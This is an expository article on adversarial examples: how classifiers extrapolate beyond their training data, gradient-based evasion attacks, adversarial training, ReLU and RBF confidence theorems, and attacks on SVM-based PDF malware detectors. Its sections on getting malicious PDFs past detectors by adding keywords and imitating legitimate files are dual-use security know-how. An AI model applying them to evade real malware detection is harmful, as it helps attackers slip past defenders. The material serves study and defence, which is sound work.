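# Adversarial examples and how classifiers extrapolate beyond their training data

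## Classifiers, test-time attacks and inputs unlike the training data

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong, usually by a change too small to alter the true class. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as images by the object they show, emails into spam and legitimate mail, or files into harmful and harmless. It learns from a limited set of labelled inputs but returns an answer for any input it is given, including those unlike anything in its training data.

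*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces attacks on simple spam filters back to 2004. The subject took its present form in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), who came from computer security, got malicious PDF files past several kinds of detector, including kernel classifiers, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper they reposted in 2017. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in December 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after barely visible changes to photographs led an image-recognition network to label them as ostriches.

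### Scores, boundaries and training error

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and computes one number for each class, called the classifier score or discriminant function. It chooses the class with the highest score. Two classes need only a single score g(x), which is negative for one class and positive for the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where the two scores are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). For an input with two features, this is a curve in the plane. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 numbers, it is a surface of 3,071 dimensions.

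Training chooses the scores. In the standard account, which Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, set out, inputs and their labels come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution D. A loss function L measures how bad an answer is, and the goal is the classifier with the smallest expected loss (the "risk") over D. Nobody knows D, so training minimises the average loss over the n examples at hand:

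(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

According to learning theory, a classifier trained on enough examples will perform almost as well as the best classifier of its type. This guarantee assumes that later inputs come independently from the same distribution D as the training examples.

Expected loss weights every part of the input space by its probability. If the training distribution D produces an input from some region once in a billion draws, misclassifying every input there rather than classifying them all correctly adds at most one billionth to the error rate. A training set of a million examples will almost certainly contain nothing from that region. Regions to which D gives almost no probability are called unsupported regions. Biggio and colleagues describe the classifier's score there as "relatively unconstrained" by risk minimisation, and Biggio and Roli add that training can assign these regions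 to any class without a substantial rise in the training loss.

A classifier may still be right in a region its training data don't cover, but the data give no reason to expect it. Its output there depends on the type of function and how training arrived at it. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a neural network continues outwards with whatever simple function it had reached at the edge of its training data. It does the same computation as on familiar inputs, so its output can look just as confident.

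### A two-feature example

Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example, such as a corner pixel that is black in every training image. The true class depends only on the sign of x₁. Classifier A uses the score x₁, and classifier B uses x₁ − 5x₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | True class | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | negative | −2 | −2 |
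| (−1, 0) | negative | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | positive | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | positive | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0.3), absent from training | positive | 1 | −0.5 |

The two classifiers give identical scores on each of the four training points, so they have the same training loss under any loss function. They would also agree on any test set from the same distribution. But if the second feature changes to 0.3, classifier B gets the input wrong. The point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from A's boundary and 1/√26, or about 0.2, from B's.

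Gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, does not correct classifier B. The adjustment to the weight on x₂ is proportional to x₂, which is zero in every example, so the weight keeps its initial value. Theorems extend this observation to some neural networks. The data do not favour A either, because the same four points would fit equally well if the true class followed the sign of x₁ − 5x₂, and A would then be wrong.

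### Test-time attacks

A test-time attack, also called evasion, changes the inputs to a trained classifier to cause errors, without altering its training data. A description of such an attack has to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget.

An attacker may aim for any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). Attacks also differ in how confidently the classifier should be wrong. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, which measures how close the boundary is. Biggio and colleagues set a maximum distance and looked for the input within it that the classifier would get wrong with the most confidence. They did this because a defender can stop an input that has only just crossed the boundary by shifting the decision threshold a little.

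The strongest assumption about an attacker's knowledge is the "white-box" one, in which the attacker knows the whole system, including the trained weights. Attackers who know less can often use a substitute model. In the limited-knowledge setting of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker collects inputs from a similar source, has the target classifier label them where possible, trains a substitute on this data and attacks the substitute. This works only because adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, which they do unevenly. When Szegedy and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that one small network misclassified all of them, the same images caused 20.3% errors in a second, smaller network. Images altered to defeat the second network caused 6.6% errors in the first. Larger random noise caused no errors in either. Some "black-box" attacks rely only on queries to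 the target, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that recent ones usually need fewer than 1,000 queries.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, measured by a specified distance. For images, this distance is usually either the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the Euclidean length of the change (the ℓ₂ norm). The budget is a crude substitute for requiring that the true class stay the same, since a small distance is neither necessary nor always sufficient for that. Other fields need different limits. A spammer can replace only so many words before the message no longer serves its purpose, and someone modifying a malicious PDF can add content but cannot safely remove any.

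With these three things fixed, the attack is an optimisation problem. For an input x with true class y, the untargeted attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The usual method is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each input number, moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and, if the result has left the permitted set, moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Then the procedure repeats. For an ℓ∞ budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

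xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size, ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π stands for the move back into the permitted set. A single step of full size ε is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced as a quick way of producing adversarial examples. On the two-feature classifiers one step is all it takes. With a budget of 0.2 per feature, the attack on B moves (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), where B's score is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. Against A, the best the same budget can do is to lower the score from 1 to 0.8.

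Loss functions of deep networks have many local maxima, so a gradient method could miss the input with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values were close together. The method therefore probably finds about the highest loss that gradients can find, but the permitted set could still contain a rare input with a much higher loss.

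These attacks are effective because the attacker searches for changes that cause errors. In an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, a network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

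Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Ideally it would be the share that no permitted change could make the classifier get wrong. Nobody can check every permitted change, so a measured value is only an upper bound, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A better attack can lower it but never raise it. The bound has often been loose. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then fell to stronger ones, and it asks for tests with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

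Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Salvatore and colleagues examined a conventionally trained network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy.

Adversarial training is the main remedy. It means training on inputs perturbed to be as hard as possible within a budget, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems, where θ stands for the weights of the network:

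minimise over θ the expected value of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples the attack produces. In the two-feature example, an attacker with budget ε per feature can lower A's score on a positive example by ε and B's by 6ε, so B now has the higher training loss and the weight on x₂ shrinks. Adversarial training in effect supplies data where there were none, but only within ε of the training points, so scores further out are as unconstrained as before.

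Networks trained with this method have become more robust, but they are still less accurate on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones. In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. The most robust network that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for the 8/255 budget classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks. An attacker can still turn about 18 in every 100 test images from right to wrong. On unaltered images, the best conventionally trained model reaches 99.5%, and the 98 robust models in the comparison average 12 points less. Part of this gap comes from older or smaller architectures, and it shrinks to 7.6 points when the robust models are compared with conventional models of the same or a similar architecture.

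### Leaving the data manifold

Natural inputs occupy very little of the space of possible inputs. An image with random pixel values, for example, almost always looks like noise. Natural inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional set called the data manifold, whose codimension is the number of dimensions of the input space minus the number of dimensions of the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class have about 20 dimensions out of 3,072, which gives a codimension of around 3,050. Their estimator tends to give values that are too low when there are few samples, but even if the true number were fifty times higher, the manifold would have only about a third of the available dimensions.

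An on-manifold change turns one natural input into another, as when a dog turns its head. An off-manifold change leads out of the set of natural inputs. In the two-feature example, the manifold is the line x₂ = 0, its codimension is 1, and the change that makes classifier B fail is short and almost entirely off-manifold. An input can therefore be unlike the training data because it is far from every training example, or because it differs slightly from one in a direction in which the training data never vary.

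Small changes in many different directions can push an image across a classifier's decision boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance grew slowly, and for a conventionally trained network the changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction. If the manifold has about 20 dimensions, at most 20 of 50 perpendicular directions can run along it, so most of these changes must lead at least partly off it. This does not prove that leaving the manifold causes the error. With a codimension in the thousands, almost any small change leaves the manifold, including random noise, which rarely fools a network at that size.

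Whether an attack succeeds by moving the input away from the training data matters for defence, because a classifier can abstain on inputs far from that data. Abstention, also called rejection, means giving no class for an input. Biggio and Roli argue that this rule can stop a blind-spot adversarial example, which fools the classifier from a region far from all training data. It cannot stop an indistinguishable adversarial example, whose internal representation (the numbers that the network computes from the input before it assigns scores) lies among those of training examples of the wrong class. Nothing in that representation distinguishes the altered input from a genuine member of the class, so the remedy has to begin in the earlier layers of the network.

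## How ReLU networks and RBF kernel classifiers behave far from the training data

If a classifier became less sure of its answers as inputs grew less familiar, its own confidence would warn of them. Most classifiers do attach a confidence to each answer. They convert the scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x) of the K classes into positive numbers that add up to 1, usually with the softmax function

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ(x)),

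and the largest pₖ is the confidence. With ten classes it is at least 10%, the value it takes when all the scores are equal. Whether it rises or falls with distance from the training data depends on what the scores are made of. A ReLU network consists of units that output max(0, z), and far from the data its scores continue in straight lines. An RBF classifier adds up similarities to stored points, each of the form exp(−γ × squared distance), and these fade to zero.

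### The linearity argument

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that the networks are too linear. Take a linear score w·x + b over n inputs, and let the attacker change each input by at most ε. The most damaging change moves every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. It shifts the score by

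ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

The limit on the change to each input stays the same as the number of inputs, n, increases, but the sum grows. Many changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the attacker can shift the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. The attack would change the class of an image with a score of 0.5, but random noise almost never would.

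For a linear classifier this calculation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%. They then did the same with deep networks, using the gradient at the original image in place of the weights (the fast gradient sign method). A network of maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A single step can only work this well if the direction calculated at the original image stays roughly right over the whole step.

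The argument could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, they should make similar mistakes. The maxout network and a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong class for 84.6% of the altered digits that both misclassified. An RBF network and the maxout network agreed on only 54.3% of the digits that both misclassified.

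Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested the assumption behind the linearity argument. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of the input space, and they calculated exactly where the straight line from an image to its adversarial version passes from one piece to the next. The image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces. In one comparison, the line crossed a median of 36% more pieces per unit of length than a line in a random direction. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the assumption is false.

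Their measurements rule out a constant gradient, but the one-step attack works as long as the gradients along the way point broadly in the same direction. A gradient three and a half times as long as the first, in exactly the same direction, would also differ from it by 250%. Networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, so they were more linear, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are too linear. But a linear score can still resist attacks if it is shallow, because the damage depends on its steepness, which is the sum of the absolute weights in the formula for the linear score.

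### Why a ReLU network becomes more confident with distance

The linearity argument is about small changes to an input. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a ReLU network's confidence almost always tends to 100% as the input moves endlessly farther from the training data. The proof has three steps.

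First, the network is piecewise affine, meaning that on each piece of the input space every score is a linear function plus a constant. At any given input, each unit either passes on its value or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, so its scores have the form f(x) = Vx + a. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns of active and inactive units, so it has finitely many pieces. Each piece is the set of inputs that satisfy N linear inequalities, so it is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Networks with convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling also have these properties.

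The inputs t·x with t ≥ 0 form a ray that starts at the origin and passes through x. Once the ray leaves a convex piece, it cannot return, because the points in between would then also belong to that piece. Since there are finitely many pieces, the ray must eventually enter one and stay in it.

On that last piece, the score of class k is t·(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. As t increases, the class with the largest vₖ·x gains on each of the others at a constant rate, so its softmax confidence approaches 100%. Suppose there are ten classes, every aₖ is zero, and the leading class gains 1 point on each of the others whenever t increases by 1. Its confidence is then 23% at t = 1 and 99.96% at t = 10.

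The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two classes have the same row of V on any piece. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. Dividing all scores by a constant "temperature", a common way to reduce overconfidence, only slows confidence's rise toward 100%. A classifier that abstains when its confidence is low will still classify these inputs.

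*Exactness at Inference* cites a proof that the linear extrapolation of ReLU networks can be correct when the true relationship is linear and the training data are diverse enough. But pixel values have no linear relationship to the presence of a frog, and an image classifier's confidence that an image contains a frog should not rise just because the pixel values grow.

### Why an RBF network becomes less confident

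Hein and colleagues set a second theorem beside the first. An RBF network computes the score of class k as

fₖ(x) = Σₗ aₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

where the xₗ are the training points and the coefficients aₖₗ come from training. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. No term in the sum can then have a similarity above exp(−γr²), so the scores of any two classes differ by at most A · exp(−γr²). Here A is the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. Far from the data all scores are nearly equal, and so are the confidences. To be precise, every class has a confidence within τ of 1/K whenever

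r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kτ) ).

With ten classes, a tolerance τ of 0.01, A = 100 and γ = 0.1, the inner logarithm is log(1.1), or about 0.095. The right-hand side is 10 × log(1,049), or about 69.6, and the required distance is its square root, about 8.3. Beyond that distance, every class has a confidence between 9% and 11%. The coefficients have little effect on the distance, since a tenfold increase in A only raises it to 9.6. The width of the kernel matters more, since reducing γ to 0.01 raises the distance to about 26.

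Experiments show the same contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random Gaussian noise to classifiers trained on handwritten digits and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of the images, a linear softmax classifier on 59.8%, and an RBF network on none. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports a similar split between modern methods on two-class problems. All the fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities for inputs unlike the training data, while a Gaussian process classifier, which also relies on similarity to training points, stayed around 50%.

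Equal confidence across classes offers protection only if the classifier can abstain. Otherwise, it still outputs the class with the highest score. The theorem also assumes that the scores have no constant term. If each class has its own constant, the scores approach those constants far from the training data, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest constant everywhere in that region.

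RBF classifiers are also vulnerable to small changes close to the data. The fast gradient sign method raised the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network to 55.4%, although its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. (The network estimates each class separately, so its confidence can fall below 10%.) Confidence is low because each unit responds only near one point, but for the same reason a unit does not recognise the same object after a shift or a rotation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of unit in deeper networks, but every model with enough RBF-like behaviour to resist the attack fitted its training data poorly.

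### Training for low confidence around noise

Changing the training is easier than changing the architecture. Hein and colleagues first filled half of each training batch with ordinary images and half with noise images, and trained the network to give all classes equal confidence on the noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast.

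Their main method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), applies the idea of adversarial training to the noise. For each noise image Z, a 40-step gradient attack looks for the nearby image u on which the network is most confident, and training then lowers the confidence there. The method minimises

average loss on training images + λ · average of [ max over ‖u − Z‖ ≤ ε of log confidence(u) ],

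with λ = 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 around each noise image. The average confidences below, in percent, are for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. "Adversarial noise" means noise images that a 200-step attack has altered to raise the confidence. The adversarial examples are test images altered within a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255.

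| | SVHN, standard | SVHN, plain noise | SVHN, ACET | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, plain noise | CIFAR-10, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test images | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Noise | 72.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0 | 94.6 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0 | 99.5 | 36.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
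| Test error | 3.53 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 8.87 | 8.87 | 8.44 |

Training on plain noise lowered the confidence on such noise, but an attacker could restore nearly all of that confidence with small changes to the noise. ACET kept the confidence close to the minimum of 10% even under attack, without increasing test error.

The last row of confidences shows that ACET lowered confidence on adversarial examples, even though its training data contained no altered photographs. Hein and colleagues had hoped for this because adversarial examples typically lie off the data manifold. The result supports the idea that some of the false confidence on adversarial examples comes from poor extrapolation, since training on inputs that resemble no photograph reduced it.

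This does not show that ACET makes a network robust. A network can be less confident and still wrong, and Hein and colleagues did not report how often the ACET networks still named the right class. Confidence is also a weak way to detect attacks. A threshold that accepts 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 test images would also accept 59% of the adversarial ones. The corresponding figure for SVHN is 27.9%.

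Part of the drop may reflect a failure of the attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, Hein and colleagues noticed that their attack on noise images either reached 100% confidence or made no progress at all. This pattern would arise if training had flattened the confidence around the starting points, leaving a gradient-based attack without a useful gradient even though confident regions remained nearby. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) points out that ACET does not guarantee the absence of such regions. It also reports much better results when ACET starts from a large collection of real images instead of noise. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein later used better-adapted attacks to break two published defences against altered out-of-distribution images (*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost)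 for Free*, 2021).

*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) confirms ACET's effect on adversarial noise but reports different results for adversarial examples. In its experiments, ACET lowered the average confidence on adversarial examples to 26% for CIFAR-10 but only to 71% for SVHN, whereas Hein and colleagues had found the larger effect on SVHN. The size of the benefit evidently depends on details of the network and the attack.

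ACET also helps little on larger images. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, Tang and colleagues found that it left the average confidence on unrelated pictures of textures at 46.5% and raised test error from 23.9% to 25.2%. Their own method replaces the noise with generated images that mix features of different classes. It lowered the confidence on textures to 38.8%, with a test error of 26.4%. On CIFAR-10 adversarial examples it reached 58%, well below ACET in the same comparison.

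### Architectures that limit confidence far from the data

No training method changes the straight-line behaviour of a ReLU network at great distances, so later work has altered the architecture. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, gave the first such modification with a proof. Their classifier mixes the network's answer with equal confidence in all K classes:

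p(class | x) = q(x) · p_network(class | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K.

Here q(x) is the estimated probability that x comes from the same source as the training images rather than from a broad collection of other images. Meinke and Hein estimate it by fitting a sum of Gaussian bumps to each source, so the network's output now depends on similarities that fade with distance, as in the RBF classifier. If the bumps for the other images are wider, they fade more slowly, so far from the training data q(x) tends to zero and the confidence in every class tends to 1/K. The formula also gives an upper bound on the confidence that any attack can reach within a ball around a given input. It doesn't change the order of the classes, so the classifier makes the same mistakes as before, but with less confidence.

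Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, obtained a similar guarantee without modelling the data. They added an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Adding an ordinary extra class is not enough, since its score grows in a straight line like the rest and may lose the race. Let G(x) be the list of numbers that the network computes just before its scores. The ordinary scores are weighted sums of these numbers, and the extra score is a weighted sum of their squares:

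f_extra(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ · Gⱼ(x)² + b, with every uⱼ > 0.

If G grows in proportion to t along a ray, the ordinary scores grow like t and the extra score grows like t². For ReLU networks, under nearly the same conditions as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, the extra class therefore ends up with the highest score in almost every direction. For any other type of network, the guarantee is weaker, but the confidence in an ordinary class still cannot tend to 100%.

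Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 assorted images, then tested it on random noise multiplied by 10,000. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of genuine test images. On all five datasets, the new network accepted none of the extreme inputs, while standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of them. On unrelated images with normal pixel values, the new network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 6.0%, compared with 51.1% for a standard network. A network with an ordinary extra class, trained on the same images but without the squares, accepted 5.7%. The improvement on realistic inputs therefore came from the additional training images, and the squares helped only at extreme distances from the training data. Rashid and colleagues left tests on adversarial examples to future work.

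Layer normalisation, a common component of recent architectures, can also keep a network's scores from growing without limit. It rescales the numbers in a layer separately for each input, so multiplying the input by a large factor hardly changes what the later layers receive. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation step anywhere in the network keeps its expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the data. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on a squared-error loss, and the expectation is over their random initial weights. In small experiments with ordinary networks, the outputs of those without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the training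 data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off.

A classifier with bounded scores can still be falsely confident. If the score for one of ten classes levels off 10 points above the others, the confidence stays at 99.96% however far the input moves from the training data. The training process matters too. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that some weights fit the training data perfectly but give unbounded outputs despite layer normalisation.

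### Bounded images and nearby attacks

The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. If they range from 0 to 1, all CIFAR-10 images lie in a box whose longest diagonal is √3,072, or about 55. A ray may leave this box long before it reaches its last linear piece. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, and measured how much overconfidence remains inside the box. They multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident, then moved each result to the nearest point in the box. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1, and 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95% after the move. For the ACET network, the median factor was 45.3, and only 3.4% stayed above 95%. This is experimental evidence that standard networks are overconfident in parts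 of the box that contain no photographs.

Neither theorem applies well to adversarial examples, because they lie so close to real images. Changing all 3,072 inputs by 8/255 moves an image by a Euclidean distance of 1.74, whereas the RBF bound in the example above starts at 8.3. With γ = 0.1, an image at distance 1.74 from a training point has a similarity of 0.74 to it, which is still far from zero.

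Correcting a classifier's behaviour far from the training data does not reliably remove adversarial examples, which suggests that this behaviour is not their main cause. Tang and colleagues' comparison includes a version of Meinke and Hein's classifier, whose confidence provably falls to 1/K far from the data. On CIFAR-10, its confidence was 10%, the minimum, on adversarial noise, but 98% on adversarial examples, slightly higher than a standard network's. Its confidence on adversarial examples was above 99% on SVHN and on a dataset of clothing images, and 64% on CIFAR-100. It fell to 10% only on handwritten digits.

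Conversely, adversarial training makes a network robust near its training images but leaves it as prone as a standard network to overconfidence on unrelated inputs, according to *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020). Since each fault can remain after the other is fixed, distance from the training data cannot by itself explain adversarial examples. An explanation must account for why the scores change so steeply within a distance of 1.74 of an ordinary image, and the linearity argument addresses this more directly than the theorems about behavior at infinity.

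## Attacks on kernel classifiers, from 2013 to 2026

The PDF detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 included kernel classifiers as well as neural networks, so adversarial examples are not limited to deep networks. A kernel classifier, or kernel machine, scores an input by its similarity to stored training points. We can use its formula to find where the gradient of the score points and where it vanishes. This matters because an attack that follows the gradient can fail either because the decision boundary is far away or because the gradient does not lead to it.

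### The score of a support vector machine

In its simplest form, a support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Its score is

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b,

where k is the similarity measure, or kernel. In a malware detector, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training file and −1 for a legitimate one, and a negative score means "legitimate". Training chooses the constant b and the weights αᵢ, which cannot be negative. Points well on the correct side of the boundary get a weight of zero, so only the others, called support vectors, contribute.

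With the linear kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = x·xᵢ, the sum reduces to w·x + b, and the gradient is the same vector w everywhere. With the RBF kernel, the gradient depends on the position:

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ).

An attacker who lowers this score by gradient descent moves away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones. A support vector at distance r contributes to the gradient in proportion to r · exp(−γr²), which shrinks quickly once r is large. Far from all support vectors, the gradient is almost zero and the score is almost exactly b.

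### Why the search can end in an unsupported region

Biggio and colleagues start from a malicious file x⁰ and use projected gradient descent to minimise the classifier's score g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max. Because the gradient contains no information about where real files lie, the search can drift into a region with little or no training data and stop where the score is flat. An input there may or may not pass as legitimate.

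An RBF machine classifies points far from the training data by the sign of b. If b is negative, it labels them legitimate, so the boundary encloses the malicious class and an attacker can evade detection by moving far enough in any direction. If b is positive, it labels them malicious, and the boundary encloses the legitimate class. The attacker then has to get inside that boundary, because a path that only leads away from known malware ends on a plateau where the detector still flags the file.

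To guide the search off such plateaus, Biggio and colleagues add an estimate of how densely legitimate files surround x. The attacker now minimises

g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n legitimate files, h sets how far the influence of each one reaches, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. It rewards inputs that resemble legitimate files. On images of handwritten digits, an attack on a linear SVM without this term turned a 3 into an image that the machine classified as a 7 but that hardly looked like one. With the term, the result looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

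The detour usually requires more changes. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a later chapter by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), adds that the term can make the search miss successful attacks in unsupported regions. This is a drawback when the boundary closes around the malicious class and the distance limit is tight.

### The PDF experiment

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files, split at random five times into halves for training and testing. Each detector's input was a list of counts, one for each of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in all. Biggio and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files.

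Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past the linear SVM. Its gradient is constant, so the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until the count reached its cap of 100, then moved on to the next. SVMs with an RBF kernel took more added keywords to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust still. An attacker who did not know the detector did almost as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled.

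The networks appeared robust because their scores were flat. Each network had one hidden layer, and its final step converted a number h(x) into a score between 0 and 1 using the function g = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). The gradient of g is g(1 − g) times the gradient of h. If h is 10, the factor g(1 − g) is about 0.00005, so a small change to the file barely affects the score. For most malicious files, the search therefore stopped after a few steps. An attacker could remove this factor by minimising h instead of g, since whatever lowers h also lowers g, but the hidden units used the same function and could be flat as well.

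The density term guided the search where the score provided no direction. It made the attack succeed far more often against the neural networks, and also against an RBF machine with γ = 1, but made it less effective against the linear SVM, whose gradient already pointed in the right direction. In this experiment, regions with little or no training data often obstructed the attacker. The attacks that succeeded against the nonlinear detectors imitated legitimate files, so a rule that rejects only unfamiliar inputs might not catch them.

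Biggio and colleagues propose enclosing the legitimate class more tightly, for example by penalizing "blind spots" during training. These are sparsely populated regions that the classifier labels legitimate. An attacker would then have to imitate legitimate files closely, which may be impossible for a file that must still contain a working exploit. They expect more false alarms, since an unusual but harmless file may fall outside the tighter boundary. They do not test the idea in the 2013 paper.

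### How a narrow kernel can feign robustness

An RBF machine can stop a gradient attack without moving its boundary. Suppose that inputs lie on a line, with a malicious support vector at 1 and a legitimate one at 3, both with weight 1, and that b is zero. The score is

g(x) = exp(−γ(x − 1)²) − exp(−γ(x − 3)²),

and the boundary is at x = 2 whatever the value of γ. The attacker starts at x = 0.

With γ = 0.1, a wide kernel, the score falls to the right, so the search moves past the malicious support vector and crosses the boundary. With γ = 1, the similarity to the legitimate support vector at x = 0 is only e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the malicious one. The score now falls to the left, so the search moves left indefinitely and the score approaches zero without becoming negative. The direction changes at γ = (log 3)/8, or about 0.14. An attacker who tried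 x = 2.1 directly would succeed in both cases.

Han and Rubinstein (2017) studied this effect on handwritten digits and spam in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*. They gave the attack 30 steps to make an SVM misclassify an input. The attack's success rate at getting a 3 classified as a 4 fell from 100% at γ = 0.01 to 53% at γ = 0.05 and 5% at γ = 0.5, while accuracy on unaltered digits stayed between 99.5% and 99.8%. Its success rate at getting spam past a filter fell from 42% to 13% as γ rose from 0.2 to 100. The attack usually failed when few support vectors were within 2/√γ of a support vector of the opposite class, so a designer could predict the failure without running the attack.

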